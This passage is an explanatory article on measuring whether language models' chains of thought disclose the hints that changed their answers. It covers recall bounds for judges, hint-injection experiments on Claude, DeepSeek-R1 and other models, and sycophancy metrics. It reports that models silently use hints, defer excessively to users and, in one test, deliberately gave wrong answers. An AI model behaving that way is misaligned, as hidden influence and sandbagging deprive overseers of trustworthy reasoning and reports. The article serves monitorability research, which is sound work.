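The experimenter observes only t, and knows that π is at least R. Recall is as high as possible if every flag falls on a hint-caused answer, and as low as possible if the judge flags all the other answers before any hint-caused ones. In both cases the extreme values occur when π equals R, which gives the theorem:

max(0, (t + R − 1) / R) ≤ r ≤ min(1, t / R)

The upper bound is Guan and colleagues' score. A judge's score is therefore the best recall that is compatible with the data.

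If the hint caused 50 of 100 greenhouse answers of B and a judge flags 40 of the 100, anywhere from 0 to 40 of the flagged answers could be hint-caused, so the judge's recall could be anywhere from 0 to 40/50. If the judge flags 70, at least 20 of the flagged answers must be hint-caused, because there are only 50 others.

| Flag rate t | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
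| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |

The middle row shows the most serious problem with the score. A judge that flags exactly half of the B answers meets the minimum and gets full marks, whether it caught all of the answers the hint caused or none of them.

Fu and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about how the model or the judge works, every value between the bounds is compatible with the observed rates. A larger sample won't narrow the interval, but a lower base rate will. If B had occurred in only 2 percent of runs without the hint, a flag rate of 0.7 would place the recall between 0.69 and 0.72. The bounds meet at a base rate of zero, so Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions, whose answers are harder to reach by chance than one of four options. Fu and colleagues report that *Beyond g-mean²*, a note published by Guan, Xie and Baker on October 20, 2026, derives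 equivalent bounds.

The choice of bound can change whether a model appears to improve after training. Fu and colleagues trained three small models to describe the role of cues in their answers, using three training methods and three judges. They scored the results separately using each bound multiplied by N1. The average score rose in all 27 combinations with the upper bound and in 26 with the lower bound. But for one model on logic problems with suggested answers, the score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points out of 100, while the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22.

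That can happen if a model becomes less responsive to hints. Suppose the judge flags 70 percent of the target answers both before and after training, and R falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The upper bound rises from 0.88 to 1, and the lower bound falls from 0.63 to 0.5. The bounds widen because the hint now accounts for a smaller minimum share of the target answers, so the flags could cover all of that share or miss a larger fraction of it.

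This makes studies that report only g-mean² harder to interpret. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write shorter chains of thought and found that g-mean² mostly held up, except under very heavy compression. The finding is reassuring about the best case, but it doesn't show whether a judge still catches the same share of cue-caused answers.

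### Noise in the rates themselves

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows p0 and p1 exactly. With a limited number of runs, the total effect is an estimate, and dividing by it can give meaningless results when it is small and noisy. In their first paper, Guan and colleagues kept every question for which the estimated effect was above zero. If a hint has no effect, the estimate will still be above zero about half the time.

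Questions that pass a stricter threshold tend to be those on which luck inflated the estimate, so their effects appear larger than they are. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy in a follow-up post, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They take 30 runs in each condition and split them at random, 60 percent to 40. They keep a question only if its effect in the larger part exceeds 1.96 standard errors, then compute the score from the smaller part, so that luck in the selection can't inflate the score.

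The correction overturned one of their own findings. On a test of whether a model would deliberately give wrong answers, its chains of thought had seemed to become harder to monitor late in training. With the new filter, fewer than 10 percent of the questions qualified from about training step 600 onward, too few to report a score. The model had mostly stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, so the apparent decline in monitorability was noise.

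The filter also discards real effects. With 18 runs per condition, the standard error for the greenhouse question would be about 0.16, and the estimated effect would have to exceed 0.31 to pass. The true effect is 0.30, so slightly more than half the time, the filter would discard the hint even though it doubles the rate of B. Bürger and colleagues avoid most of this problem by sampling up to 1,000 chains of thought per condition to select the cases and another 1,000 to score them.

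### Why removing the hint doesn't label an answer

Bürger and colleagues argue that we can't determine whether a hint influenced a single response by running the prompt again without the hint and checking whether the answer changes.

Chance alone can change the answer. If a hint had no influence and the model chose B 30 percent of the time either way, two independent runs would still produce B with the hint and something else without it 21 percent of the time. In the greenhouse example, retesting a particular B answer would give a different answer in 70 percent of reruns, so the label for the same text would depend on the rerun.

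Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but adding the hint to the prompt still slightly changes the scores of many tokens, even if the model treats the hint as irrelevant. Where two tokens are nearly tied, a slight change is enough to swap them, and the text that follows can then lead to a different answer. Deleting a comma might do the same. If the hint changed the answer this way, it would be a but-for cause of the answer, and the label would be correct in that narrow sense. But the change would be no evidence that the model gave any weight to the professor's opinion. Better evidence would be a rate measured over many questions, showing that answers move mostly toward the hinted option.

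Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, has a subtler flaw. Suppose the greenhouse answer depends on one random number r between 0 and 1, which decides the word after "the most abundant greenhouse gas". If we ignore the other options, "so" leads to A and "but" leads to B. The sampler writes "so" if r is below 0.4 with the hint, or below 0.7 without it, and otherwise writes "but". The model therefore answers B 60 percent of the time with the hint and 30 percent without it, as before.

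With the hint, a run with r = 0.5 and a run with r = 0.8 both produce "but" and end in B. Without the hint, r = 0.5 would give A, while r = 0.8 would still give B. The same-seed test therefore labels the first answer as caused by the hint and the second as unaffected, although the text and the network's computation are identical in both runs. The runs differ only in r, a random number that the network never received.

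Bürger and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure influence on the distribution of answers, and that experiments of this kind can't label individual chains of thought. This is persuasive if the label is meant to describe how the model reached its answer. Someone who wants only a but-for label could reply that the two runs differ, since one answer would have changed without the hint and the other wouldn't have.

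That reply needs a *coupling*, a rule that matches each run with the hint to a run without it. Fu and colleagues point out that an experiment with a stated coupling can produce genuine pairs of potential outcomes, but that reusing a seed doesn't guarantee one. In the one-draw example, the experimenter could give the run without the hint the same number r, a fresh number, or 1 − r. Each choice yields B in 30 percent of runs without the hint, but the hint would have caused 50, 70 or 100 percent of the B answers, respectively. These shares match the three columns of the table of 100 runs.

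A stated coupling makes the but-for label definite and lets other people reproduce it. It can also save computing time. In this example, reusing r cuts the variance of the estimated total effect from 0.45 to 0.21 per pair of runs, so the experimenter needs fewer than half as many pairs for the same precision. The total effect is the same under every coupling, but the labels depend partly on the sampling software, so an engineer could change them by rewriting the sampler without changing the model.

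Even these benefits shrink as texts get longer. Once the run without the hint writes a different word, the same random numbers are used for different choices. The number used to choose between "but" and "so" in one text might be used to choose between two adjectives in the other. After that, sharing a seed may be little better than using a new one.

### No certified negatives

Testing a judge for false alarms requires answers that the hint did not influence, and these are as hard to identify as the influenced ones. R gives a minimum for how many answers the hint caused, but it cannot show that any particular answer was uninfluenced, so none of the B answers given with the hint can serve as a confirmed negative.

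Runs with answers other than B aren't necessarily safer, because a two-way hint could have pushed some of them toward A. A judge that flagged one of the runs pushed toward A would be right about the influence, but the flag would count as an error under N1. Runs without the hint are free of its influence, but they are too easy because a judge can pass by checking whether the text refers to the hint, without working out what role it played.

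For this reason Bürger and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and they acknowledge the drawback that a model would get a perfect score if it named every cue as influential in every response. To check that their judge wasn't simply flagging everything, they compared its labels with 498 of their own and found 93 to 95 percent agreement, depending on the dataset. This suggests that the judge labels the texts much as people do, but it can't show whether the texts are true.

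Guan and colleagues instead wrote their own negatives, texts in which the model mentions the hint and gives the hinted answer but reaches it for other reasons. Their judge rarely flagged these, which suggests that it does more than detect a mention of the hint alongside the hinted answer. But handwritten texts can make the reasons for an answer plain, whereas a sampled chain of thought that omits a decisive hint may read exactly like one where the model didn't need the hint.

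### The same dispute about people

Psychologists argued over a similar problem in the 1970s. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually all of them denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued from this and other experiments that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments and often explain them with plausible theories instead.

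Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, that an effect on a group is a poor standard for judging what individuals report about themselves. A factor can shift a group's average without affecting everyone in it, and a person who experienced only one version of an experiment can't compare it with the other.

The excess fraction, R, limits this objection. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and that 25 percent would have chosen it if position had no effect. R is then 0.15 / 0.40, or three-eighths. If all the shoppers who chose that pair denied that position affected their choice, up to five-eighths of them could have been right, but at least three-eighths were mistaken, even though no one could prove any particular shopper wrong. In Fu and colleagues' terms, the flag rate would then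 be zero, and so would both bounds on causal recall.

Language models are easier to study than shoppers in that an experimenter can ask the same model the same question a thousand times, with no memory carried from one run to the next. The rates therefore describe one model on one question, not a group of people with different tastes. Smith and Miller's objection still applies to the individual runs.

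## Experiments that add a hint to the prompt

Most published figures for how often models leave a hint unmentioned come from one experimental design:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model now gives the hinted answer.
4. Have a judge check whether the new chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

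In the greenhouse example, the model might answer A at first and B once the professor's sentence is in the prompt. Such a case is a *switch*. If the model answers A, C or D despite the hint, the experimenter drops the case, whatever the text contains. The result is a *disclosure rate*:

F = (switches where the text acknowledges the hint) / (all switches)

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the measure this way, on the stated assumption that the model is deterministic. If each prompt had exactly one answer, any change would have to come from the added text. In practice, answers to the same prompt vary between runs, so some switches happen by chance.

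Keeping only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer favors questions where it rarely gives that answer without the hint, and on those questions a switch is better evidence that the hint caused the answer. On any one question, though, the filter doesn't raise the share of hinted answers that the hint caused, because the runs with and without the hint are sampled independently.

Experimenters can strengthen the evidence further through their choice of hints and questions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) uses only incorrect hints, because a model that gives a correct hinted answer may have known it already. The paper treats every choice of the hinted wrong option as objective evidence of influence. This goes too far, because a model can choose a wrong option without the hint, as it often does with B in the greenhouse question. The stricter *CRoS* (2026) adds incorrect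 hints only to questions that the model answered correctly without them, and it uses open-ended questions so that a guess is unlikely to match the hint. Its results therefore cover only cases where a hint led a model away from a correct answer.

### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and that their chains of thought never mentioned the ordering. When the cue favored wrong answers, the models wrote detailed arguments for them. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.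 This drop is solid evidence of an average effect because measuring it doesn't require identifying which answers the cue changed.

The models Turpin and colleagues tested wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested three models trained to reason at length and seven that were not, using seven kinds of cue and questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a Stanford professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 59 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but not the reasoning training, did so 7 percent of the time. The other two reasoning models reached 47 and 68 percent, and the highest rate among the seven models without reasoning training was 13 percent.

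These rates depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked one option, as it had marked the correct options in earlier examples, the reasoning models acknowledged the square in 17 to 35 percent of switches. When the user objected to the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure, the rate was near zero for every model. Zaman and Srivastava later ran the test on three small models without reasoning training. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, the models did not mention the hint in at least 80 percent of switches, and they almost never mentioned it when it was metadata or a black square.

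Chua and Evans suspect that the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models comes partly from training. Developers of non-reasoning models often used a second model to score whole responses, including the reasoning, while DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were correct. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that gave the same answer, it usually gave a higher score to the one that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because they didn't have the scoring models the developers used.

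A model could also get a high disclosure rate by crediting the professor's opinion whether or not it affected the answer. To check for this, Chua and Evans measured the share of responses crediting a cue that were switches. For the professor's opinion, that share was 63 percent for R1 but only 24 percent for the Gemini reasoning model, which had the highest disclosure rate of the three.

### Six hints and a correction for chance

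The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with six types of hint:

- Sycophancy: a Stanford professor indicates the answer.
- Consistency: the prompt contains an earlier turn, written by the experimenters, in which the model already gave the answer.
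- Visual pattern: a black square marks the answer, as it did in a series of examples.
- Metadata: tags attached to the question contain the answer.
- Grader hacking: a piece of checking code accepts only that answer.
- Unethical information: a message announces that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system, gives the answer and leaves the model to decide whether to use it.

Chen and colleagues also tried to correct for switches that would have happened by chance. Among cases where the model's original answer was not the hinted one, let p be the share that switch to the hinted option and q the share that switch to some other option. A question with n options has n − 2 that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If chance switches are equally likely to land on any new option, about q/(n − 2) of the cases will reach the hinted option by chance. The estimated share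 of switches that the hint accounts for is then

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

and the corrected disclosure rate is

F_norm = min(1, F / α)

Suppose that, on four-option questions, the model switches to the hinted answer in 20 percent of cases and to one of the other two options in 6 percent. Chance then accounts for 3 of the 20 points, so α is 0.85. Dividing by α raises a raw disclosure rate of 25 percent to about 29 percent.

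This has the same form as the score that Guan and colleagues use for judges, with α in place of the excess fraction, so it is also a best case. Fu and colleagues' lower bound, with the same substitution, gives about 12 percent in this example.

Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 percent of the time across the six types of hint, and R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Claude disclosed the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorized access, 41 percent of the time, and R1 disclosed them 19 percent of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models tended to disclose hints less often on harder questions. Training an earlier snapshot of Claude on difficult math and coding problems raised disclosure at first, but the rate leveled off at 28 percent on MMLU and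 20 percent on GPQA.

Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without much written reasoning. It may be harder for a model to leave out a cue it used when it needs the written reasoning to reach its answer.

### Newer models and a replication

Young adapted the six hints to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA at a temperature of zero, once without a hint and once with each type of hint. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same incorrect answer. The five types that add text to the prompt produced 10,276 switches, and Young's main judge found that the model's text acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them.

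| Model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates differ by almost 25 points.

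R1's rate is nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the judge applied a broader standard. The wording of the hints did change a good deal. For instance, Chen and colleagues showed the model a snippet of checking code, whereas Young told it in plain English which answer the automated grader expects.

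Which types of hint are disclosed most often seems to depend on the model, the task and the wording. Young's models disclosed hints about unauthorized access most often (79.4 percent), followed by hints about the grader (77.7), metadata (69.9), a professor's opinion (53.9) and the model's own supposed earlier answer (35.5). *Unspoken Hints*, a study of GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash on math and logic problems, found instead that framing a hint as an opinion encouraged acknowledgement, and that hints framed as leaked data were more often used silently. Of the two models that Chen and colleagues tested, Claude disclosed the more worrying hints more often than average, and R1 disclosed them less often.

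Also in 2026, a replication of Chen and colleagues' experiment covered 30 models, including ten versions of Claude. A person designed the tests, and automated software from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran them. One aim was to check a claim in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. According to the card for Claude Opus 4, the model used hints much less than its predecessors, and in some settings essentially not at all. Later cards described such tests as no longer workable for recent models.

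The replication found that every Claude model still followed hints, but newer versions did so less often than the two that Chen and colleagues had tested, especially when the hint was wrong. The two accounts are partly compatible because the effect depends on the hint. An incorrect opinion from the user hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a test that used only the user's opinion would have had almost no switched answers to score. Leaked grading code had a large effect, and the model followed an incorrect black square on 24 percent of eligible questions.

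The replication also found that all 30 models disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave R1 a set of logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A wrong hint may be harder to follow without mentioning it, since it conflicts with the model's own reasoning and the model has to account for the conflict. For many of the newest commercial models, however, the judge received only a summary of the reasoning, so the summarizer could have left out a mention of the hint.

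Later tests of R1 did not replicate the original figures. R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, for reasons that remain unclear, and it disclosed them far more often than the original 39 percent. The choice of judge may explain much of the difference in disclosure, because an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave a rate close to the original on the same texts.

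### Answers the model could have found unaided

The gap between correct and incorrect hints may have a simpler explanation. A correct hint can produce a switch only on a question the model first got wrong, and models often get such questions right on a second try. When the replication repeated these questions without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct answer about 15 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31 percent. If the same success occurs with a hint in the prompt, the protocol records a switch to the hinted answer. The judge then marks the chain of thought as omitting the hint, even though the model didn't rely on it.

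Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't remove these cases because it assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. That is a reasonable approximation when the experimenter picks the hinted option at random, since that option is then no more likely than the others to be the model's second choice. But when the hint is correct, a model that corrects its own mistake switches to the hinted option.

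Suppose a model gets 100 four-option questions wrong. When the prompt hints at the correct answer, the model switches to that answer on 30 questions and to another option on 6, and it acknowledges the hint in 9 of the 30. Under the formula, chance accounts for 3 of the 30 switches, so α is 0.9 and the corrected disclosure rate is 33 percent. But if the model would have answered 15 of the questions correctly without the hint, as Sonnet 4.5's rate suggests, the hint may account for only 15 switches. The 9 acknowledgements would then give a disclosure rate of 60 percent.

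To test this explanation, the replication sampled each wrongly answered question five times without a hint and dropped every question the model got right at least once, which removed about 41 percent of them. The median gap between correct and incorrect hints fell from 34 to 19 points, but the gap stayed positive for all 30 models. Some of the remaining gap could have the same cause, since a question that the model solves one time in ten would pass this filter more than half the time.

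The judge's standard may also contribute to the gap. The judge counted a hint as disclosed only if the text both mentioned it and depended on it. When the hint is correct, a model can mention it and also give a sound argument for the answer, which makes the dependence hard to see. Counting any mention as disclosure reduced the gap to about 21 points. The replication made these two corrections separately. If they overlap little, applying both could remove most of the gap.

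The samples were also small, since most models had only a few dozen questions on each test that were eligible for a correct hint. The direction of the gap is consistent enough to take seriously, but its size is uncertain. Incorrect hints mostly avoid the problem of self-correction, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they provide no evidence about models that silently use correct information.

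### Comparing models on different questions

A disclosure rate covers only the questions where the hint worked, and there may be few of them. Guan and colleagues' filter keeps a question only if the hint clearly raises the rate of the target answer. In a test of three Qwen models trained on R1's output, on average only 16 to 17 percent of GPQA questions passed this filter, as did 3 to 5 percent of questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. When the samples were redrawn 100 times to check how stable the selection was, between two and six of 500 MATH problems passed every time, depending on the model.

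With so few questions left, the estimates are noisy. A larger dataset would reduce the noise, but each model would still be scored on a different set of questions, the ones where it switched its answer. Suppose two models both acknowledge the hint in 60 percent of their switches on easy questions and 30 percent of those on hard ones. If half of the first model's switches are on easy questions, its disclosure rate is 45 percent. If only a tenth of the second model's are, its rate is 33 percent. The first model would rank as more candid in a table, although the two differ only in which questions the hint makes them switch on.

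The example is plausible, since Chen and colleagues found less disclosure on harder questions. Young's models all received the same questions, but the share of runs that ended in a switch ranged from 20.2 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, so their disclosure rates cover different subsets of those questions. Comparisons between cues have the same weakness. In Chua and Evans's experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched on 7.5 percent of questions when the cue was the professor's opinion and on 43.5 percent when it was black squares.

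An experimenter could compare two models only on questions where both switched. That would remove the difference in questions but leave even fewer of them. Reporting rates separately for easy and hard questions would be a useful compromise.

### Any edit can change an answer

Adding a hint to a prompt can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the hint's meaning, just as deleting a comma can. Researchers can check for this by making an irrelevant edit of similar size and counting how many answers change.

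Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much this control can matter. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 percent of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, R1 changed its answer on 14.1 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase test, the result of the gender swap could have been mistaken for evidence of bias.

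Longer edits changed more answers. As the share of reworded text rose from 5 to 60 percent, the share of answers that changed rose from 6 to 14 percent for a small Llama model on one medical task. Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to the length of the edit they were testing. They then revisited a study reporting that gender and writing style affected models' medical advice. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, and all 5 involved the same smaller model and added expressive language.

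Repeated sampling doesn't solve this problem. In the same reanalysis, 14 of 24 comparisons showed a larger difference than the model's run-to-run variation could explain, but in 12 of those 14, the difference was no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. A thousand runs with a hint and a thousand without can establish that the added sentence changed the rate, but not that the model responded to the professor's opinion rather than to incidental wording.

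The control can hide real effects, because a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning of a question, particularly in medicine. It doesn't hide large ones, though. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, two Llama models changed their answers in 87 and 96 percent of cases.

Irrelevant edits affect hint experiments less than these figures suggest, because the experiments count only changes to one particular answer. If an irrelevant edit changes 14 percent of answers on four-option questions, and the experimenter picks the target at random from the other three options, only about 5 percent of answers will change to the target. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) added neutral text to statistics questions for 26 models and found no consistent rise or fall in accuracy. This is some further reassurance, but accuracy can stay level while some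 answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

Chua and Evans ran a control of this kind by putting "Please answer this question:" before each question. The phrase changed between 1 and 4 percent of answers, depending on the model, while most of their cues changed 10 percent or more. Chance can't explain most of those switches, but it could explain many of the switches in the weakest conditions. When the prompt contained an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, the Gemini reasoning model switched on 2.2 percent of questions, compared with 1.4 percent for the neutral phrase. Its disclosure rate for that cue was zero, but the cue may have had little influence on its answers.

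Young's visual hint is something like an accidental control. It reorders the options so that the target comes first, instead of marking an answer with a black square. Each prompt contains only one question, so the model can't detect a pattern, and the order carries no information about the answer. The reordering produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, or about 3 percent. The hint about an earlier answer produced 650 switches in the same number of runs. If 186 of those were also due to chance, and none of those 186 texts acknowledged the hint, the disclosure rate among the remaining switches would be about 50 percent instead of 35.5. For the hint about unauthorized access, which produced 3,232 switches, the same correction would raise the rate by only about 5 points.

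### What a disclosure rate averages over

A model can have a lower disclosure rate than another without being silently influenced more often. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest disclosure rate in Young's experiment, at 39.7 percent, but hints changed its answer in only 22.4 percent of runs, so unacknowledged switches made up about 14 percent of all its runs with a hint. Qwen3.5-27B had a much higher disclosure rate, 68.3 percent, but it switched twice as often, so unacknowledged switches also made up about 14 percent of its runs. This combined figure is useful alongside the disclosure rate when deciding which model to trust with misleading prompts.

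A wrapper can raise a model's disclosure rate to 100 percent without making the model any better at reporting what influenced it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* describes a wrapper that checks whether the model's explanation credits the hint. If it doesn't, the wrapper removes the hint and the model answers the original question. If the model is deterministic and the check is always right, every remaining switch to the hinted answer comes with an explanation that credits the hint. This protects users from unacknowledged hints.

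These experiments measure how often, on average, a particular model's text acknowledges a particular hint on questions where that hint tends to change the model's answer. With a good control for irrelevant edits, they can also show that the hint's content caused most of the changes in answer. Neither result necessarily holds for another hint, or for the questions that the filter removed.

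## User opinions and sycophancy

A black square next to option B has no bearing on greenhouse gases. A professor's opinion does, because professors are right more often than chance, so a model that follows one may be behaving reasonably. A switch to the professor's answer could support three separate claims:

- The model relied on the opinion.
- It gave the opinion too much weight.
- It hid having done so.

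*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user more than the user's opinion warrants as evidence. A model can do this openly, by writing "the user says B, so B", and it can also give an opinion the right weight without mentioning it. To show that a model relied on a user's opinion, an experimenter needs evidence that the opinion changed the answer or its probability. To show sycophancy, the experimenter also needs a standard for how much the opinion was worth as evidence. Hiding that reliance requires an omission and, in the everyday sense of the word, some intent to conceal, which the omission alone can't establish.

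### How far should an opinion move the answer?

Bayes' rule gives a standard. In the greenhouse example, the model answers B in 30 percent of runs without the hint. Treat that rate as its prior probability for B, and suppose the adviser is right 60 percent of the time, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. Then

P(B | adviser names B) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40/3) ≈ 0.66

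The hint raised the rate of B to 60 percent, a little less than the rule allows. The rates for the other options also fit the rule, which gives about 20 percent for A, 5 for C and 10 for D. With the hint, they were 25, 5 and 10. The model relied on the professor's opinion without giving it too much weight, but the chain of thought never mentioned the opinion.

The verdict depends on how good the adviser is.

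| Adviser is right | Probability of B by Bayes' rule | A rise from 30 to 60 percent is |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 30% | Excessive |
| 40% | 46% | Excessive |
| 60% | 66% | Slightly cautious |
| 90% | 92% | Much too cautious |

It also depends on which errors the adviser tends to make. Carbon dioxide is a tempting wrong answer. If three-quarters of the adviser's errors on this question were B when the answer was A, the same 60 percent adviser would justify only 53 percent.

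How often a model gives an answer is an imperfect measure of how probable it considers that answer. Suppose a model always gives the answer it considers most probable. If it assigns 40 percent to A and 30 percent to B before the hint, it will answer A. If the hint then makes B more probable than A, it will switch to B in every run, and each switch will be consistent with Bayes' rule. A single switch to a user's answer is therefore not evidence that the model gave the user's opinion too much weight.

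### Measuring the excess

Early research mostly measured how often models agreed with users. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that sycophancy grows with model size, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that the human ratings used in training favor responses that agree with the user (both described in *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). More recent studies try to separate agreement from justified updating, and they reach different conclusions about how much weight a user's opinion deserves.

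*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of a user's opinion with that of a third person's. Models estimated probabilities for questions such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. Each model gave its estimate with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named third person's opinion, then with the same opinion from the user. The table gives the average shifts in log-odds.

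| Model | Shift for a third person's opinion | Further shift if the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

The total shift for GPT-4o-mini was 0.40, enough to raise a probability of 50 percent to about 60 percent. Most of that shift occurred regardless of who held the opinion. The small Llama model shifted much more, and almost all of its shift depended on the opinion being the user's. The extra influence of the user's opinion is hard to justify unless users know more than the third person.

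Atwell and colleagues also measure error against Bayes' rule, using each model's own stated prior and likelihoods. This measure is less helpful here because its rational posterior includes the other evidence but not the opinion, which gives the opinion a weight of zero. They report that sycophancy increases error when a model has already moved too far, but this has to be true if the opinion pushes the estimate further in the same direction. When a model had moved too little, the user's opinion usually brought it closer to the Bayesian answer, which they describe as right for the wrong reason.

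Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, set the warranted weight at zero on purpose. They chose 349 propositions on which users were unlikely to know anything a model didn't, and they removed prompts that contained new evidence. Two judges then estimated how strongly each prompt and each response supported the proposition. The score is 100 times the slope β in

logit(response) = α + β × logit(prompt)

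where logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and each proposition has its own α and β. The slopes are averaged over propositions. With a score of 28, a user who goes from undecided to 90 percent sure moves the response from 50 to about 65 percent.

In August 2026, GLM-5.2 scored highest among eight flagship models in ordinary conversation. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1, which was indistinguishable from zero. Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task that presupposed a doubtful claim, with GLM-5.2 reaching 70 and Claude Fable 5 reaching 19. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered, such as a doctor asking for a discharge report based on a doubtful reading of the symptoms.

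They concede that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs would do well on their test. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found signs of this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, which compared how often models adopted answers suggested by the user and by sources described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. In half the cases, the suggested answer was correct and the model's own was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent of the suggestions from users and 98 percent of those from trustworthy sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21 and 27 percent. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it hardly distinguished between users and trustworthy sources.

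In the same study, models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 percent. Bayes' rule requires a change in that direction, but we can't tell whether it was large enough without knowing the models' initial confidence. Shapira and colleagues also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is some evidence that the models weren't agreeing to please the user, but it is limited because both prompts also said that only factual accuracy would count.

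Language models seem to use some of the same mechanisms to defer to users and to accept correct answers from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small open models, choosing the weights only from examples of deference to users. The models then deferred less, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. A mechanism for adopting users' claims is therefore evidence that a model relies on those claims, but showing that it relies on them too much requires other evidence.

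### Does it matter who holds the opinion?

If a professor's opinion is better evidence than a beginner's, a model that is equally likely to follow either one must be giving at least one of them the wrong weight. Researchers can therefore detect bad weighting by varying the speaker's expertise, even when they don't know the right weight.

Wang and colleagues tested this on seven models of about 7 billion parameters. With an incorrect user opinion in the prompt, the models chose the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time on average. This cued rate includes questions where they would have chosen the same wrong option anyway. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed the rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) reports a similar result for 14 newer models and 42,000 factual questions, with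 claims of expertise changing accuracy by no more than 2 points. Accuracy depended more on the user's stated confidence and on whether the opinion was attributed to someone else.

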